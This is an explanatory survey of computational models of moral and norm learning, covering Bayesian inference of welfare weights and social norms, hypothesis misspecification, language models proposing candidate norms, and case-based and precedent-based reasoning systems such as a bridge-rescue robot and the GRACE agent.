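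Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.5 to herself, 0.3 to kin, 0.1 to her in-group and 0.1 to all people, and has no special attachments. Her brother is kin, in her in-group and a person, so his α is 0.5, while a stranger from another group gets 0.1. A unit of welfare counts for 0.5 if it is hers, 0.25 if it is her brother's and 0.05 if it is the stranger's. She would give up one unit if her brother gained more than two, or if the stranger gained more than ten. The model assumes that she is likely, but not certain, to choose the better option, and that she is more likely to choose it when its advantage is larger.

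An observer who sees someone refuse to give up one unit so that a stranger can gain eight learns something about the weight she places on all people, which helps predict how she will treat other strangers. Among 20 people there are 380 judgments of how much one person values another, but only 120 weights. The learner has even less to learn from data because it assumes that members of a group have similar weights. It models each person's weights as drawn from a bell curve around the group's average, and infers the averages and the individual weights together. It therefore has an expectation about a group member before seeing her act.

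Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this learner on 20 artificial agents in two groups. It received 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own relatives and members of its group. It soon estimated their weights well, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain. The simulated agents followed the learner's model of how people decide exactly, so the test shows that the learner can recover such weights, but not that real people have them. Even the smallest sample contained an average of 25 decisions per agent, though each decision involved different stakes.

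A learner who knows other people's values must still set her own, and the model has two mechanisms for this. In external alignment, she moves her weights towards those of the people she cares about. In internal alignment, she changes her weights to fit an attachment that her current weights do not explain, as in May's account of how American attitudes towards gay people changed. When a quarter of the simulated agents in each generation formed an attachment to a randomly chosen agent, concern for outsiders outweighed concern for kin and in-group after three generations. When agents mostly formed attachments to those they already met often, the same shift took about ten generations. Hatred of one person can narrow a learner's concern in the same way, so internal alignment does not inherently lead to better values.

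This model leaves out many moral distinctions. It accounts for consent, promises and intentions only through their effects on people's welfare.

### Eight judgments from each respondent

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the same structure to human data from the Moral Machine website. The site shows visitors 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must stay on course or swerve, killing different people or animals in each case. Kim and colleagues replaced the six relationships with 18 abstract features of the characters and their situation, such as being old, female or a doctor. A respondent's utility for an outcome is the sum of the survivors' features, each multiplied by the weight she gives it. As in a reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two utilities into a probability that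 she swerves. Unlike a reward model's score, each utility is a sum of named features, so anyone can see why the model prefers one outcome.

Eight yes/no answers cannot determine 18 weights. The model fills the gap with information about the respondent's group. Suppose the group's average weight for sparing a young character is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one respondent's own answers suggest a weight of −1, with a standard error of 1. The model combines the two figures in proportion to their precision, which is one over the square of the spread:

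$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1)}{4+1} = 0.6.$$

The model would predict that she spares the young character 65 percent of the time, although her own answers alone would suggest 27 percent. With four times as many answers pointing the same way, the estimate would fall to 0. Borrowing from the group's answers improves predictions on average but makes them less accurate for people who differ from their group, who have to give more evidence of their views than conformists do.

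To test the model, Kim and colleagues drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 people from 10,000 respondents, and treated each sample as one group. They trained the model on each person's first eight judgments and predicted the other five. The smallest sample therefore had 32 training judgments and the largest 1,024. They compared the model with three simpler ones:

| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights |
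|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Each character | One set for everybody |
| Benchmark 2 | Each abstract feature | One set for everybody |
| Benchmark 3 | Each abstract feature | A separate set for each person, with no group |
| Full model | Each abstract feature | A separate set for each person, tied together by the group |

The gap between the first two benchmarks isolates the benefit of abstract features. A model with a weight on "old" can apply what it learns from an old man to an old woman. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between the full model and Benchmark 2 to individual differences, and the gap between the full model and Benchmark 3 to the group. The full model and Benchmarks 1 and 2 became more accurate as the number of respondents grew, but Benchmark 3 did not, since it cannot use one person's answers to predict another's.

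The last two gaps are harder to interpret than the first. The full model also learns which weights tend to go together. For example, someone who gives a high weight to infants will probably give a high weight to pregnant women too. None of the benchmarks can learn these correlations, so some of the full model's gain may come from them.

A further check compared the model's predictions with response times, which had not been used to fit it. The 1,727 American respondents took longer over dilemmas where the predicted chance of swerving was near 50 percent. This suggests that the model captures something about which choices people find hard.

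However, this test only compares structured models with less structured ones, and doesn't include a neural network trained directly on the same judgments. The researchers chose the abstract features, and every test dilemma came from the website that supplied the training data, so the results don't show whether the weights would help with other decisions, such as kidney allocation. The "group norm" in this model is only an average of weights, which doesn't specify what is permitted or forbidden. If half of a group favours the old and half favours the young, the average weight will be near zero and describe almost nobody.

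### Prohibitions and obligations in an orchard

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that infers norms in the strict sense, as rules that an action either complies with or breaks. Their framework extends the Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act in turn after turn, their actions change the state of the world, and each collects its own rewards. In a norm-augmented Markov game, each agent also has beliefs about which norms everyone else mostly follows, and pays an internal cost for breaking a norm it believes in. Its reward becomes

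$$R'_i = R_i - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu)\, C_i(\nu)\, \nu(h),$$

where P is the agent's probability that norm ν is in force, C is the cost, and ν(h) is 1 if the agent's history h breaks the norm and 0 if it doesn't. In practice, the learner in the main experiment simply obeyed every norm whose probability had reached 0.95 and ignored the rest.

The world is a grid with apple trees, a river and territories that belong to different agents. Agents gain by eating apples. Apples grow back faster where more are left, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. A prohibition consists of an action and a result it must not have, such as moving onto a square with an apple in another agent's territory. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30 percent of the river is dirty, an agent in the role of cleaner has to clean it within 20 steps.

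The learner watches the others and calculates how likely their actions would be under each norm. To do this, it plans from their position, working out the value of each available action with and without the norm. Consider an agent choosing between two equally convenient apples, one on its own land and one on a neighbour's. Without a property norm, it chooses its own apple 50 percent of the time. With the norm, and the violation cost of 1 that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used, that rises to 73 percent. Each such choice is therefore 1.46 times as likely under the norm, close to the ratio for the trays. The starting probability was also 0.05, so the learner would need 16 of these choices to reach the threshold. When no neighbour's apple is within reach, the two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so the learner gains nothing by watching.

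In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms. The learner had 300 steps to find these norms among 68 candidates (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations). Recall is the share of the real norms that the learner accepted, and precision is the share of the accepted norms that were real. The last two columns are approximate because they are averages over 13 runs.

| Steps | Recall | Precision | Real norms accepted | False norms accepted |
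|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

The Bayesian learner found four of the five norms in 300 steps, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast with the millions of steps that model-free learners need. Model-free learners find out by trial and error which actions are rewarded, without representing the norm or how the world works. But the figure of millions comes from other papers, which used different worlds and norms. The Bayesian learner also started with a list of possible norms that included all five, a model of how its world works, and knowledge of what the other agents wanted.

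More recent evidence does suggest that model-free learning is slow. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer in simulated cafés, shops and post offices, each with one of 50 arbitrary hidden norms, such as a ban on using a certain door. They trained two versions of a model-free learner from scratch on each norm for a million steps. In familiar layouts, these learners finished their errands without breaking the norm only 8 and 13 percent of the time, and in new layouts only 2 percent. This is still not a direct comparison, because these learners, too, had no list of candidate norms.

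### Why the learner accepted too many norms

If a learner accepts a norm when its probability reaches 0.95, at least 95 percent of the norms it accepts should be real. Only about 32 percent were real for this learner, so its probabilities were far too high. The starting probabilities did not cause this, since 68 candidates at 0.05 each imply 3.4 real norms, fewer than the actual five. The number of false norms also depended little on the number of real ones. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, the learner still accepted about nine false ones.

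Some false norms came from accidental regularities. The agents kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw them move beside a very dirty one, and it often concluded that nobody may move when more than 55 percent of the river is dirty. An agent that obeyed this rule would stand still when the river most needed cleaning. More generally, the learner only compares how well behaviour fits the norm with how well it fits no norm. In the example of the two apples, it compares a 73 percent chance of agents choosing their own apple under the norm with a 50 percent chance without it. If agents choose their own apple more than 62 percent of the time, for whatever reason, the learner's belief in the property norm will approach certainty.

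Other false norms overlapped with real ones. A cleaner who cleans whenever the river is more than 30 percent dirty also cleans whenever it is more than 40 percent dirty, and the list contained separate obligations for these two levels and five others. A learner that considered whole sets of norms would attribute the cleaning to the 30 percent rule and leave the 40 percent rule at its starting probability. But 68 candidates form 2⁶⁸ possible sets, about 300 billion billion. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore updated each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force, so the same behaviour counted as full evidence for every overlapping rule.

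The precision figure counts both kinds of mistake equally. But an agent that believes in both the 30 percent rule and the 40 percent rule behaves no worse than one that believes only in the first, while believing in the ban on moving does real harm.

A norm that learners infer by mistake can also become real once enough agents obey it, and a newcomer who then infers it is correct. In another experiment, three learners started with no experienced agents to watch, so they tried out norms they were unsure of and observed one another doing so. They converged on shared norms, many of them useless. One of the most common was a rule against moving while facing east.

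The learner also missed the norm that farmers had to pay the cleaner in apples. After 300 steps, its belief in this obligation averaged only 0.4. To pay, a farmer had to catch up with the cleaner, and often failed to. The learner counted these failures as evidence against the obligation. People easily recognize a failed attempt to meet an obligation. If a man runs after a bus shouting that somebody has left a purse behind, they can tell he thinks he should return it, even if the bus gets away. A learner that could recognize the farmers' attempts would have had the evidence it needed to infer the norm.

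In a further experiment, old agents died and new ones had to learn norms from those still alive. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to die out even with lifespans of 600 steps. This was partly because each obligation applied to only one role, so a newcomer had only one or two agents to learn it from.

### When the true norm is not on the list

Everything so far assumes that the true norm is among the candidates. Suppose that agents leave a neighbour's apples alone only while the neighbour is nearby. None of the 68 candidates depends on where the owner is. With more observations, the learner will become sure of one of two wrong conclusions: that taking a neighbour's apples is always wrong, if agents choose their own apples more than 62 percent of the time, or that no such norm exists, if they choose them less often.

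The failure is worse when the learner assumes that exactly one candidate is true. Suppose each observed action had a 10 percent chance under norm A and a 5 percent chance under norm B. Both norms predict people's behaviour badly, but because A makes each action twice as likely as B does, a learner that starts with equal confidence in both is 97 percent sure of A after five actions. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that such methods reason about which hypothesis is correct without considering whether any of them is.

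In their example, a robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm down because she wants the cup closer to the table. Distance from the table is not among the features the robot can consider. An ordinary learner would treat the push as evidence about some other feature. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate a confidence parameter, β, along with the person's goal θ:

$$P(u \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)}.$$

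C is the cost of the person's input u if θ is her goal. At β = 0, the model treats her pushes as random, and at high values of β it treats them as nearly perfect. If no θ explains the pushes well, the estimate of β falls for every θ and the robot learns little from each push. This stops the robot from drawing a confident wrong conclusion, and a designer can use the low estimate as a warning that a feature is missing.

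The warning is least reliable when the list of hypotheses is long. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot with many hypotheses will often find one that explains the person's input fairly well, and will wrongly treat the rest of the input as noise. In the orchard, for example, the property norm would fit most of what the agents did, and their occasional raids on absent neighbours would look like ordinary lapses.

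A learner that notices a poor fit must still decide how to respond. Suppose a new employee has worked out that staff with at least four years' service may sign a certain form, and then twice sees a colleague with 15 years' service turned away. The refusals may be mistakes, the colleague may be a special case, or the permission may end at 14 years. If it ends at 14 years, a colleague with 16 years' service, not yet seen trying to sign, would be refused too. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed an abstract version of this problem, with 16 numbered inputs and 8 percent of the labels wrong. For one such sequence of examples, a rule with an upper limit had a probability of 0.71 and a special case had a probability of 0.21.

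Even so, whether it was best to consider the richer kind of rule depended on how much extra computation this required, how many predictions remained and whether the explanations disagreed on the next input. With few predictions left, it was better to note the exception without considering richer rules. When Li, Chen and colleagues gave the same histories to language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, the models' predictions changed after the failures, but their decisions about whether to consider richer rules did not.

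Acting on uncertain beliefs creates another problem, because a learner's actions affect what it observes next. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies learners that pick a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and act on it, as the orchard agents did when they tried out norms. If none of the hypotheses is true, such a learner may settle on one anyway or keep switching between them forever.

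### Language models as a source of candidates

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan wrote their 68 candidates by combining a few conditions and thresholds, and suggested that a language model could supply prior probabilities for norms instead. With better priors, a learner would need fewer observations. If a returned tray is 1.5 times as likely under the norm, a newcomer who gives the norm a starting probability of 0.5 needs to see 8 returned trays to pass 0.95, compared with 15 if she starts at 0.05 and 25 if she starts at 0.001. A norm missing from her list has a probability of zero, which stays at zero however many returned trays she sees.

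Language models are good at guessing ordinary norms, as *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports. A model with this knowledge could give a high prior to returning trays and a very low one to "do not move while facing east", which would remove many of the orchard learner's mistakes. But it would also need more cases to learn a real norm that happens to be strange.

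Several recent systems combine a language model with Bayesian updating, though mostly to learn something other than norms. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that works out the rules of simple video games, for which there are more than 10²⁰ possible sets of rules. The learner keeps 20 candidate sets, weights them by how well they explain what has happened, and repeatedly changes one rule at a time. A language model estimates how likely a previous player would be to give a piece of advice if a candidate set were true, and it also proposes rules that the advice suggests. The prior itself simply favors fewer rules. A norm learner could use a remark such as "we don't do that here" in the way this learner uses advice.

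In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), the task is to find a hidden rule about arrangements of blocks. The language model writes the candidate rules itself, as English sentences. The system turns each sentence into code, scores it against labelled scenes and keeps 25 candidates in proportion to their scores. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) is closer to moral learning. A language model fills in details of the situation, and a fixed probabilistic model infers people's relationship from their actions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' learner mostly took this kind of fact as given.

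*Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (Yu and Thompson, 2026) is the closest work on norms. In the experiment, 58 pairs of people chose spaces in a virtual car park. Partners got a discount if they picked different spaces of the same colour and paid heavily if they picked the same space. They agreed on procedures by chat, such as taking turns at the cheapest space. A language model wrote five programs per pair from the chat and the first half of the choices. On the second half, the best-fitting programs had an average match of 0.66 with what people chose, compared with 0.045 for random choice and 0.56 for programs that trained people wrote for some of the pairs. The lead over the human-written programs may come partly from having five attempts. Yu and Thompson selected programs by fit and did not keep probabilities over them, and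 the pairs often stated the norm almost outright in their chats.

A language model can still leave the right norm off the list. *HypoSpace* (2025) asked models for many different explanations of the same observations. Their explanations were usually valid, but the models increasingly repeated the same few as the number of possible explanations grew. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), a language model found a rule equivalent to the true one for 44 percent of rules, while a Bayesian learner that searched logical combinations of the features did so for 82 percent. The Bayesian learner had the advantage of a hypothesis space well suited to logical rules, and nobody can guarantee such a good fit for the norms of an unfamiliar workplace.

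Having the language model do the updating too has worked less well so far. In *NormGym*, each model wrote down what it believed the hidden norm to be, with a confidence score, and revised this over 200 steps. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 5, then completed its errands without a violation 55 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44 percent, but 91 percent when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm. The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all when they watched others comply.

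In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a norm that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It then observed other agents make 173 moves that would have broken this norm, none of which drew a penalty, but it dropped the norm only after it was penalized itself. Every violation in *NormGym* draws a penalty, so one such move was enough to rule the norm out. Even a learner that assumed half of all violations go unpunished would have cut its odds on the norm by a factor of about a thousand after ten such moves.

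## Deciding new cases from precedents

A casuist decides a new case by comparing it directly with judged ones, whereas logic programs and Bayesian learners first infer a rule from the judged cases and then apply it. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, trace casuistry to theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries, and note that modern scholars rejected it partly because it is easy to manipulate. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988).

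On their account, a casuist starts from paradigm cases, where almost everyone can see what is right. If a man has borrowed his neighbour's ladder and the neighbour asks for it back, he should return it. The casuist then varies the circumstances. Perhaps the neighbour lent a hunting knife, and now wants it back while drunk and threatening his brother. The paradigm creates a presumption that borrowed things should be returned, and the casuist asks whether the new circumstances overcome it. Hard cases either fit a paradigm only loosely or, like the knife, fit two paradigms that give opposite answers.

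Jonsen and Toulmin both worked with an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. They reported that its members usually agreed about what to recommend but gave different reasons for it.

### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

McLaren's *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2006) discusses two programs that use case-based reasoning, in which a computer handles a new problem by finding and comparing similar old ones.

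The program Truth-Teller compares two situations in which somebody has to decide whether to tell the truth. A person encodes each story as a set of people, relationships, possible actions, and reasons for and against each action. The program matches reasons of the same kind, looks for facts that make a reason stronger or weaker, and writes a short comparison. Suppose a doctor is thinking of hiding a serious diagnosis from a patient, and a woman is thinking of hiding a surprise party from her brother. In both stories, silence might make somebody happier. But the patient has to make decisions about treatment, which strengthens the reason to tell him.

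Professional ethicists graded Truth-Teller's comparisons. Their grades show how sensible they found the comparisons, but not whether the program could judge a case, because the program leaves the verdict to the reader.

SIROCCO uses a larger set of cases, taken from the published opinions of an American engineering society's ethics board. A person describes a new dilemma as a sequence of facts in a restricted vocabulary. The program first searches quickly for past cases with the same types of fact. It then checks the best candidates more closely for people in similar roles doing similar things in a similar order. Finally, it lists past cases and provisions of the engineers' code that may be relevant. SIROCCO was tested on whether it suggested the same cases and provisions that the board had cited. It did better than an ordinary text search but matched the board only in part.

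The past cases matter because the code is abstract. An engineer who reads that public safety comes first doesn't learn whether to report a colleague's doubtful calculation to the city. She learns much more from a past case in which the board answered a similar question. But SIROCCO doesn't reach a verdict either, so neither program explains how a settled case determines the outcome of a new one.

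### One correction on a bridge

The philosopher John Horty has given a formal account of how to decide new cases from precedents. He treats a reason as the premise of a default rule, which holds unless something overrides it, and he ranks the rules by priority. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a simulated robot that learns such rules and priorities from corrections.

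The robot has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. Other people use the bridge, and the robot may knock them into the river. People also fall in from the bank and drown unless the robot pulls them out. Two default rules cover these dangers:

$$\delta_1:\ \text{someone is on the bridge} \rightarrow \text{do not push anyone off}$$
$$\delta_2:\ \text{someone is in the water} \rightarrow \text{rescue them}$$

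To decide what to do, the robot looks for a set of rules S that it can accept together:

$$S = \text{Triggered}(S) \setminus \big(\text{Conflicted}(S) \cup \text{Defeated}(S)\big).$$

A rule is triggered if the facts and the conclusions of the rules in S together imply its premise. It is conflicted if they imply the opposite of its conclusion. It is defeated if a triggered rule of higher priority contradicts it.

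Suppose a man is standing on the bridge, and the robot's quickest route to a drowning woman is straight through him. The robot calculates that no action satisfies both duties and adds this to its facts. Without a ranking, it can accept either δ₁ alone or δ₂ alone, so it chooses at random. If it chooses δ₁, it spares the man and carries on with its delivery. The judge then sends a correction with the duty the robot should have followed (rescue) and the reason for it (someone was in the water). The robot ranks δ₂ above δ₁, and from then on δ₂ alone is the only acceptable set when the two rules conflict. If the robot had happened to choose δ₂, the judge would have had nothing to correct, and the robot would choose at random again the next time.

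The learner gets this much from a single correction because this judge supplies the relevant fact and the duty that follows from it, as well as a label. The three-feature learner heard only "wrong" or "fine" and had to work out which features mattered.

| Later case | What the correction implies |
|---|---|
| A different man blocks the way to a different drowning woman | Rescue her |
| Someone is drowning and the bridge is empty | Nothing new, since δ₂ already requires a rescue |
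| Three people block the way | Rescue, because the robot records only that someone is on the bridge |
| A small child blocks the way | Rescue, unless the robot can record that it is a child |
| The robot could stop a theft by pushing a man off the bridge | Nothing, because no rule about theft has a place in the ranking |

A lawyer might distinguish the case of the child from the precedent by pointing to a relevant difference and deciding the new case the other way without overturning the old one. The robot can learn to do this too. Suppose its list of facts includes "a small child is on the bridge", and the judge objects when it pushes the child. The robot adds a third rule, that a child on the bridge is a reason not to push, and ranks it above δ₂. The earlier correction still applies to adults. But if the list has no fact about children, the only reason the judge can cite is that someone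 is on the bridge, which would reverse the earlier correction instead of making an exception to it.

The robot can also learn more from a correction than the case supports. Dargasz's procedure ranks the judge's reason above every rule the robot was following at the time, whether or not they conflicted. Suppose a robot that knows only δ₁ ignores a drowning woman while somebody crosses a bridge far away. It could have saved her without pushing anyone. The judge's correction rightly gives it δ₂, but also ranks δ₂ above δ₁, so the robot learns that it may push people off bridges to save others.

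### What the robot did with its ranking

Dargasz trained the robot by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Separate neural networks learned to deliver the parcel, to rescue people and to predict when a step would push someone. The judge, a program with a fixed ranking, corrected the robot over 100 practice runs.

In the 1,000 test runs that followed, the robot always delivered its parcel, and it carried out a rescue in all 631 runs in which someone fell into the water. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, exactly as often as it detected a conflict between its two duties, so it had learned the judge's ranking perfectly.

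Another agent did better in the same simulated world. Dargasz trained it on a single score that combined delivery, rescue and not pushing, with weights calculated to put the moral goals first. It pushed nobody and made a rescue in all 874 runs where someone fell in. When a person blocked the bridge, it waited one step for them to move and still arrived in time. The robot with the ranking never evaluated waiting as an option, because it equated the duty to rescue with taking the single next step its rescue network recommended. Any delay therefore counted as a breach of duty, and the robot registered a conflict even though a short wait would have satisfied both duties.

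Dargasz replies that the rival had learned how long people take to drown in this particular simulation, which a robot beside a real river could not know. The rival had also learned where people fall in, and would wait there. This is a fair point about overfitting, but the ranking ignores the odds altogether. Dargasz put the robot in the dilemma 1,000 times, with a 50 percent chance that a collision would push the man in and a 10 percent chance at each step that the woman would drown. The robot saved her 761 times and pushed him in 456 times. When the chance of drowning rose to 30 percent per step, it saved her only 413 times and pushed him in 450 times. A judge seeing these results might well want a different ranking.

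Both agents did poorly when Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge. The robot made 99 rescues across 396 test runs in which someone fell in, and the rival made 61 across 791. The robot's ranking was still correct, but its rescue network kept steering it to the old spot. Retraining that one network fixed the problem, whereas the rival needed new weights and complete retraining. Separating the norm from the skill made the repair easier, but it did not make the robot's behaviour generalize without retraining.

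The judge and the robot could also disagree about what a shared duty required. The judge expected the robot to stay off a bridge while anyone was on it, but the robot had learned only to avoid collisions. The judge also expected it to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it rescued the nearest person first. Correcting the robot's ranking could not resolve either disagreement.

### A therapy assistant with two duties

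*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents in general, including ones built on language models. GRACE has three parts. A moral module uses default rules to work out which types of action are permissible, the agent chooses an action, and a guard blocks the action unless it is of a permitted type. A human or a committee can correct the moral module by naming the action it should have required and the reason.

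In the main example, an AI therapist starts with rules to protect private data and to follow the patient's expressed wishes, with wishes ranked above privacy. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The privacy rule requires the therapist to protect his location, so the therapist does nothing. An adviser says it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. GRACE then adds a rule for foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy.

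The patient then sends the same message with a plea not to intervene. Both his wish and the danger now outrank privacy, but the moral module has received no correction that covers a conflict between the two. It therefore permits the assistant either to report the danger or to respect his wish. The choice is left to the agent, which can estimate how serious the risk is and whether intervening would help. If the agent decides to report, the guard can still check that the number the agent dials belongs to an emergency service.

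The gap in GRACE is at least easy to find, because anyone who reads the ranking can see that it doesn't compare a patient's wishes with foreseeable harm. They can then ask the adviser before a patient's life depends on the answer. Until someone does, the decision is left to a system whose main purpose is effective therapy, though its overseers may have assumed they had already made it. Jahn and colleagues cite proof-of-concept versions for reinforcement learning and for language models, but they have not yet evaluated the full design or tested how well it takes advice from real overseers.

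### Precedents compared with written rules

Horty's method needs somebody to list the relevant facts in advance. In *Case Law Grounding*, first circulated in 2023, Chen and Zhang (2025) left the cases in ordinary language. A program converts each case into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and retrieves the 15 past cases whose numbers are closest to those of the new one. A person or a language model marks which of the 15 are good precedents. The program then combines the decisions in the marked cases into a verdict.

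The experiment tested judging from precedents on two tasks. In one, judges decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities. In the other, they rated how toxic social media posts were on a five-point scale, and had to match the ratings of people who had seen such content, some of whom had also been its targets. The human judges were 35 members of the Reddit communities and 60 online workers. Other judges, human and machine, worked from written guidelines instead. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the judgments were with precedents than with guidelines.

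| Group whose decisions the judges had to match | Human judges | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: had seen it, not targeted | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity: had seen it and been targeted | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains, but the two conditions did not contain the same information. The precedents were the group's own past decisions, from the same source as the correct answers in the test, while the guidelines recorded what a community or a researcher had chosen to write down. If moderators routinely remove advertisements for game servers but the rules never mention them, judges who see past removals have an advantage however they reason. The study shows that past decisions predict new ones better than these guidelines do, but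 it didn't compare precedents with rules carefully derived from the same decisions.

After marking the precedents, the human judges also gave their own verdicts, which did not have to follow from those precedents. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines, so reading relevant examples was not enough. People were apparently better at recognizing which earlier cases resembled the new one than at deciding it, and their accuracy rose when the program drew the conclusion for them. The pattern was reversed in AmItheAsshole, where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than guideline-based ones. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's unusual tolerance of doubtful posts may explain the difference.

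### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on principles

Reddit's moderators had already made thousands of decisions, but nobody has a comparable record for most of the questions people put to an AI system. Feng and colleagues propose a way to build one, which they began with 33 requests for legal advice, many from Reddit. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of AI response would be appropriate and which facts would change their minds. One request came from the owner of a mobile game company who sold user data and wanted a legal strategy. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether any players were minors and whether the advertisers also collected data.

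GPT-4 then wrote variations on each request. In one version of the games case the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it but keep it to themselves, and in a third they share it with the company. Members of the public would rate five possible responses to each version, from a refusal to detailed advice. Feng and colleagues expect some variations to make poor precedents, because people have no firm view about them or because an essential detail is missing.

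Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that people can agree on how to decide a case even when they can't agree on principles. The argument comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls such results "incompletely theorized agreements". Two people might agree that an online service should treat a 12-year-old differently from an adult, one because children are easily exploited and the other because parents should decide. A model can learn from their shared verdict without either having to convince the other. By contrast, when Anthropic asked about a thousand people to help write principles for its AI, two groups disagreed sharply over whether the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, and the majority's principles prevailed.

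This is a good reason to collect judgments of cases, and it matches what Jonsen and Toulmin saw on their commission. However, Caputo does not report an experiment in which the same people judged both principles and cases, so we don't know how much more they would agree about the cases. Commissioners who meet regularly and must produce a report also have reasons to compromise that an online rater lacks. And people who agree on one verdict don't always agree on the next case. The person worried about exploitation might extend the protection to a confused 80-year-old, while the person who cares about parents' authority would not.

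Caputo also objects to letting experts choose which facts to vary, because any difference they overlook never gets tested. He would have the public choose principles, such as fairness, and have a language model generate cases to illustrate them. When people who chose different principles reached the same verdict, the system would record an agreement it could rely on. But he admits that it would be impractical to give a model enough examples to discover every relevant difference for itself.

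### Does similarity presuppose a rule?

The main objection to casuistry is that nobody can call two cases similar without already having a rule about what matters. Sunstein himself writes that "[e]verything is similar in infinite ways to everything else". The punch and the surgeon's cut both break the skin, and both might happen on the same day of the week. Anyone who says that consent separates them is already making a claim about when harm is wrong.

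Suppose a learner judges each new case by whichever of the four labelled cases from the first section shares the most features with it. The surgeon's slip differs from the careless driving, which is labelled "wrong", only in consent, and from the deliberate cut, which is labelled "fine", only in intention, so the two precedents tie. The learner will judge the slip fine if consent counts for more than intention, because the cut is then closer, and wrong if intention counts for more. When all three features count equally, the closest precedents agree on only one of the four open kinds of case, the returned bicycle.

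Sunstein has two replies, as Caputo presents them. The first is that general principles constrain judges even less. In *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case that upheld forced sterilization in the United States, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned from the public welfare, a principle broad enough to justify almost anything. He did not test it against more specific principles that also explained the earlier cases. The second is that firm judgments about particular cases deserve priority. People compare cases, state a modest principle that explains their verdicts, and test it on further cases. The standard of similarity develops along with the verdicts, so nobody needs a complete one at the start. Sunstein later conceded that this does not fully solve the problem and that analogy needs some theory.

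The objection is clearly right that machines need some standard of relevance before they can learn from cases. Truth-Teller needed types of reason, SIROCCO needed a vocabulary of facts, and the robot needed a list of what to notice on a bridge. Chen and Zhang's program relied on a language model's measure of similarity in meaning. But a standard of relevance provides much less than a norm does. The robot's designer specified that people on bridges and people in the water both matter, and the robot still had to learn which group took priority.

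Chen and Zhang's human judges chose precedents without stating why they were relevant, and their choices led to accurate verdicts. This gives the casuist some support. The judges may have been following rules they could not put into words, but a community could still use their judgments without first agreeing on what those rules were.

### Conflicting precedents and growing exceptions

The robot's learning procedure can't resolve contradictions between precedents. Suppose one judge teaches the robot that rescuing comes first, and a second judge later teaches it the opposite. The procedure only adds to the ranking, so each rule now outranks the other. Horty's theory doesn't allow such a ranking, but if the robot applied the definitions anyway, each rule would defeat the other and the robot would recognize neither duty. It would then go on delivering its parcel, even if that meant pushing the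 man off the bridge and leaving the woman to drown. A designer can prevent this with a simple check for circles in the ranking, which would also show her which two corrections to reconcile.

Poor retrieval is harder to detect. When Chen and Zhang simulated smaller searches, some retrieved no precedent with the right answer, so the right verdict was impossible whichever precedents were chosen. Accuracy stopped improving at three retrieved cases for one group and five for another, but was still rising at ten for the Games community. They advise against very small searches, because nobody can tell how many cases are enough without knowing the correct answers. An auditor who reads the precedents behind a verdict can tell if they are irrelevant, but she won't find a better one that the search missed unless she looks for it.

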